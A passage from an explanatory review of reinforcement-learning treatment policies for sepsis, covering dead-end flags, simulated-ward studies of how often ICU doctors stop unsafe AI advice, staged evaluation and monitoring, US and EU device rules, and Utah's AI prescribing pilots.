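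Their system gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. If the best achievable Q-value for a treatment is −0.8, the patient has at least an 80% chance of dying after that treatment, even with the best possible care from then on. Under the safety rule, a policy should choose a treatment no more often than the patient's remaining chance of recovery, here at most 20% of the time. A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, serves as a cross-check.

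The system was trained on sepsis patients from the Boston database and tested on 282 who died and 2,660 who survived. It raised a red flag 48 hours before death for 2.7% of the patients who died, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. Because there were many more survivors, the flags would pick out about eight patients who died and five who lived if both rates applied to the whole test group.

A red flag doesn't mean that a patient is beyond help. In theory a dead-end has a value of exactly −1, but Fatemi and colleagues set the red threshold at −0.25, which worked best on their data. The records also count a patient as having died when staff withdrew treatment, so some apparent dead-ends may be cases where doctors had given up. A hospital that withheld care after a flag would make the prediction come true. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone treatment.

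Flags on treatments may also be wrong, because confounding by severity can make a high dose look deadly. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores and estimated values before the first flag. This eases the concern only to the extent that the records capture how ill the patients were. The system also used an ordinary Q-learning method that can misjudge rare treatments, and nobody had tested it at a second hospital. It might be useful as a prompt to reassess a patient, since the estimated values changed sharply 4 to 8 hours before a flag.

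### How often doctors stop bad advice

Most designs rely on a doctor to catch errors that other safeguards miss. Researchers at Imperial College London, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors on a simulated ward (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise the doses. The researchers had written all the advice themselves, making it safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The unsafe advice recommended far too much or far too little.

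Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and 29% of the safe ones, if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion on an unsafe recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have corrected them, but they had not stopped the dose themselves.

At those rates, in a hospital where only 100 of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would let 17 unsafe ones through and stop about 2,900 safe ones. Only about 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, so staff might reasonably begin to approve recommendations with little checking.

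The experiment was also easier than real work because a third of the advice was unsafe, the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and they were under no time pressure. Subtler errors would presumably be harder to spot. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

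Even advice that doctors reject may influence them. The vasopressor doses they prescribed changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, the earlier of VASSPR's two thresholds was 0.1. A researcher playing a nurse then tried to change each doctor's mind in one of the unsafe cases, and two junior doctors gave in.

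In the 2023 experiment, explaining the AI's suggestion barely changed its effect on doctors' fluid doses, although designers often hope that explanations will help doctors recognise mistakes. The 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients on a screen. The AI's suggestion changed their doses by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. How useful a doctor found the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

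In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors on the simulated ward were looking. The doctors paid more attention to the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. The doctors also didn't look back at the patient's chart more often after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were trying to work out what was wrong.

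Sceptical doctors may also reject good advice. RL is supposed to find treatments that doctors would not have chosen, and at the bedside a useful one can look much like an error. Rejecting everything unfamiliar protects patients from the policy's worst advice, but it also denies them most of the benefit of using the policy. Zhao therefore argues that researchers should evaluate the doctor and the software together, and record what the doctor saw, how long they took and when they overrode the advice.

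### Six steps from records to routine use

Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder. The last column below applies each step to a policy for vasopressin.

| Step | Question | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the problem match the real decision? | Whether the records show the dose given or only the dose ordered |
| 2. Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Whether doctors both gave and withheld the drug in similar patients |
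| 3. Estimation | Does the policy seem better than current care? | Several estimators, the effective sample size and a simple rule for comparison |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive reasonable changes? | Other rewards, time blocks, hospitals and patient groups |
| 5. Prospective evaluation | Does it help when staff use it? | A silent trial, then limited use, then a controlled trial |
| 6. Lifecycle monitoring | Does it go on helping? | Doses, deaths, overrides and changes in the data |

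OVISS showed a weakness at the fourth step of this scheme, where its benefit was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks. Zhao adds that the evidence should be stronger when an action takes effect quickly and can't be undone. A hospital could reasonably try reminder messages after much less testing than vasopressor doses would need. The order of the steps is sensible, but it comes from a narrative review, and nobody has shown that policies that pass the early steps are more likely to succeed in trials.

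In a silent trial, the software runs on live patients and stores its recommendations, but staff don't see them, so bad advice puts no patient at risk. This is the first time the policy has to work with only the information that has arrived so far. The trial can show how often data are late or missing, how often the software abstains, and how often it recommends something that a panel of doctors considers dangerous.

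A silent trial can't show that the advice works, because every patient still gets the treatment their doctor chose. A concordance analysis of the hidden advice would be open to the same confounding as one on old records. A silent trial also can't show how doctors would react to the advice. Li and colleagues place studies of how staff work with the system after the silent trial, and a randomised trial after those studies. They found that none of the learned policies for heart pumps had reached even the silent stage.

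### Monitoring a policy that changes its own data

Once doctors follow a policy, the hospital's new records partly reflect the policy's recommendations. Suppose it recommends vasopressin early for nearly everyone and doctors comply. After a year, the hospital has few recent patients who started late, so it can no longer tell whether starting early was better. Retraining on those records would mostly reinforce the policy's existing recommendations.

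Patients whose doctors overrode the advice don't provide a fair comparison, because the reasons for overriding it often aren't in the records.

Zhao recommends monitoring which actions the policy suggests, how different groups of patients fare, how uncertain the estimates are, how often doctors override the suggestions and whether data quality changes. A large shift should lead staff to review, withdraw or retest the policy. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures, because a score that harms patients can still become more accurate.

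Deaths are the most important outcome to monitor, but a change in mortality can take a long time to detect. If a policy raised mortality from 30% to 33%, a hospital would need about 3,800 patients treated under the policy and as many treated without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counts of hazardous doses and overrides can change within days, so they are better early warnings, although they can't establish whether the policy helps patients.

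A hospital could keep a fair comparison going by continuing to randomise some decisions, most naturally those between nearly equal options. If the software and the doctor both consider two doses acceptable, the software can pick one at random and record the probability of that choice. With patients' consent and ethical approval, the hospital would then collect data without the confounding in the original records. It should also keep those records, as they may be its only evidence of how patients did without the policy.

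### What the law requires

In the United States, the safeguards required by law depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

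A written threshold for starting vasopressin would easily pass the second test, but a learned policy for septic shock probably would not, because a doctor at the bedside can't check a Q-value that depends on the later treatment of thousands of other patients. For devices that rely on computer models, Li and colleagues point to Food and Drug Administration guidance that calls for specifying exactly what the model is for and what evidence makes it credible for that use. A policy tested for weaning patients off a pump would therefore need new evidence before anyone used it to decide who gets one.

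The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could do. The software belongs in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III, the strictest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor policy would therefore seem to belong in class III, even if a doctor approved every dose. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can override it and know about the tendency to trust such systems too much. The Imperial College experiments suggest that the ability to override is useful but will not stop every bad recommendation.

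### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets software prescribe rather than only advise, with less supervision as the software builds up a record. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. It can do so only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

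The first such pilot for prescriptions covers renewals by a company called Doctronic, under a 12-month agreement. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then the system renews on its own and reviewers sample about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

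In October the state allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, a hard limit like those described above.

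KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a platform that evaluates symptoms and recommends medication. The description doesn't indicate that the platform uses reinforcement learning, so the pilot is better treated as an example of giving a system authority in stages than as a test of learned treatment policies.

The stages suit a low-risk treatment, but 500 patients is a small number for finding rare mistakes. If the software made a serious error once in every 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing one would be about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. From the 101st patient on, the physician would see the error only after the prescription had gone out. With acne cream, the likely result is a rash and a change of treatment. A vasopressor policy with the same error rate could kill someone before the review. A hospital that copied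 Utah's stages would therefore need far more patients in the first stage, and probably should never move beyond it.
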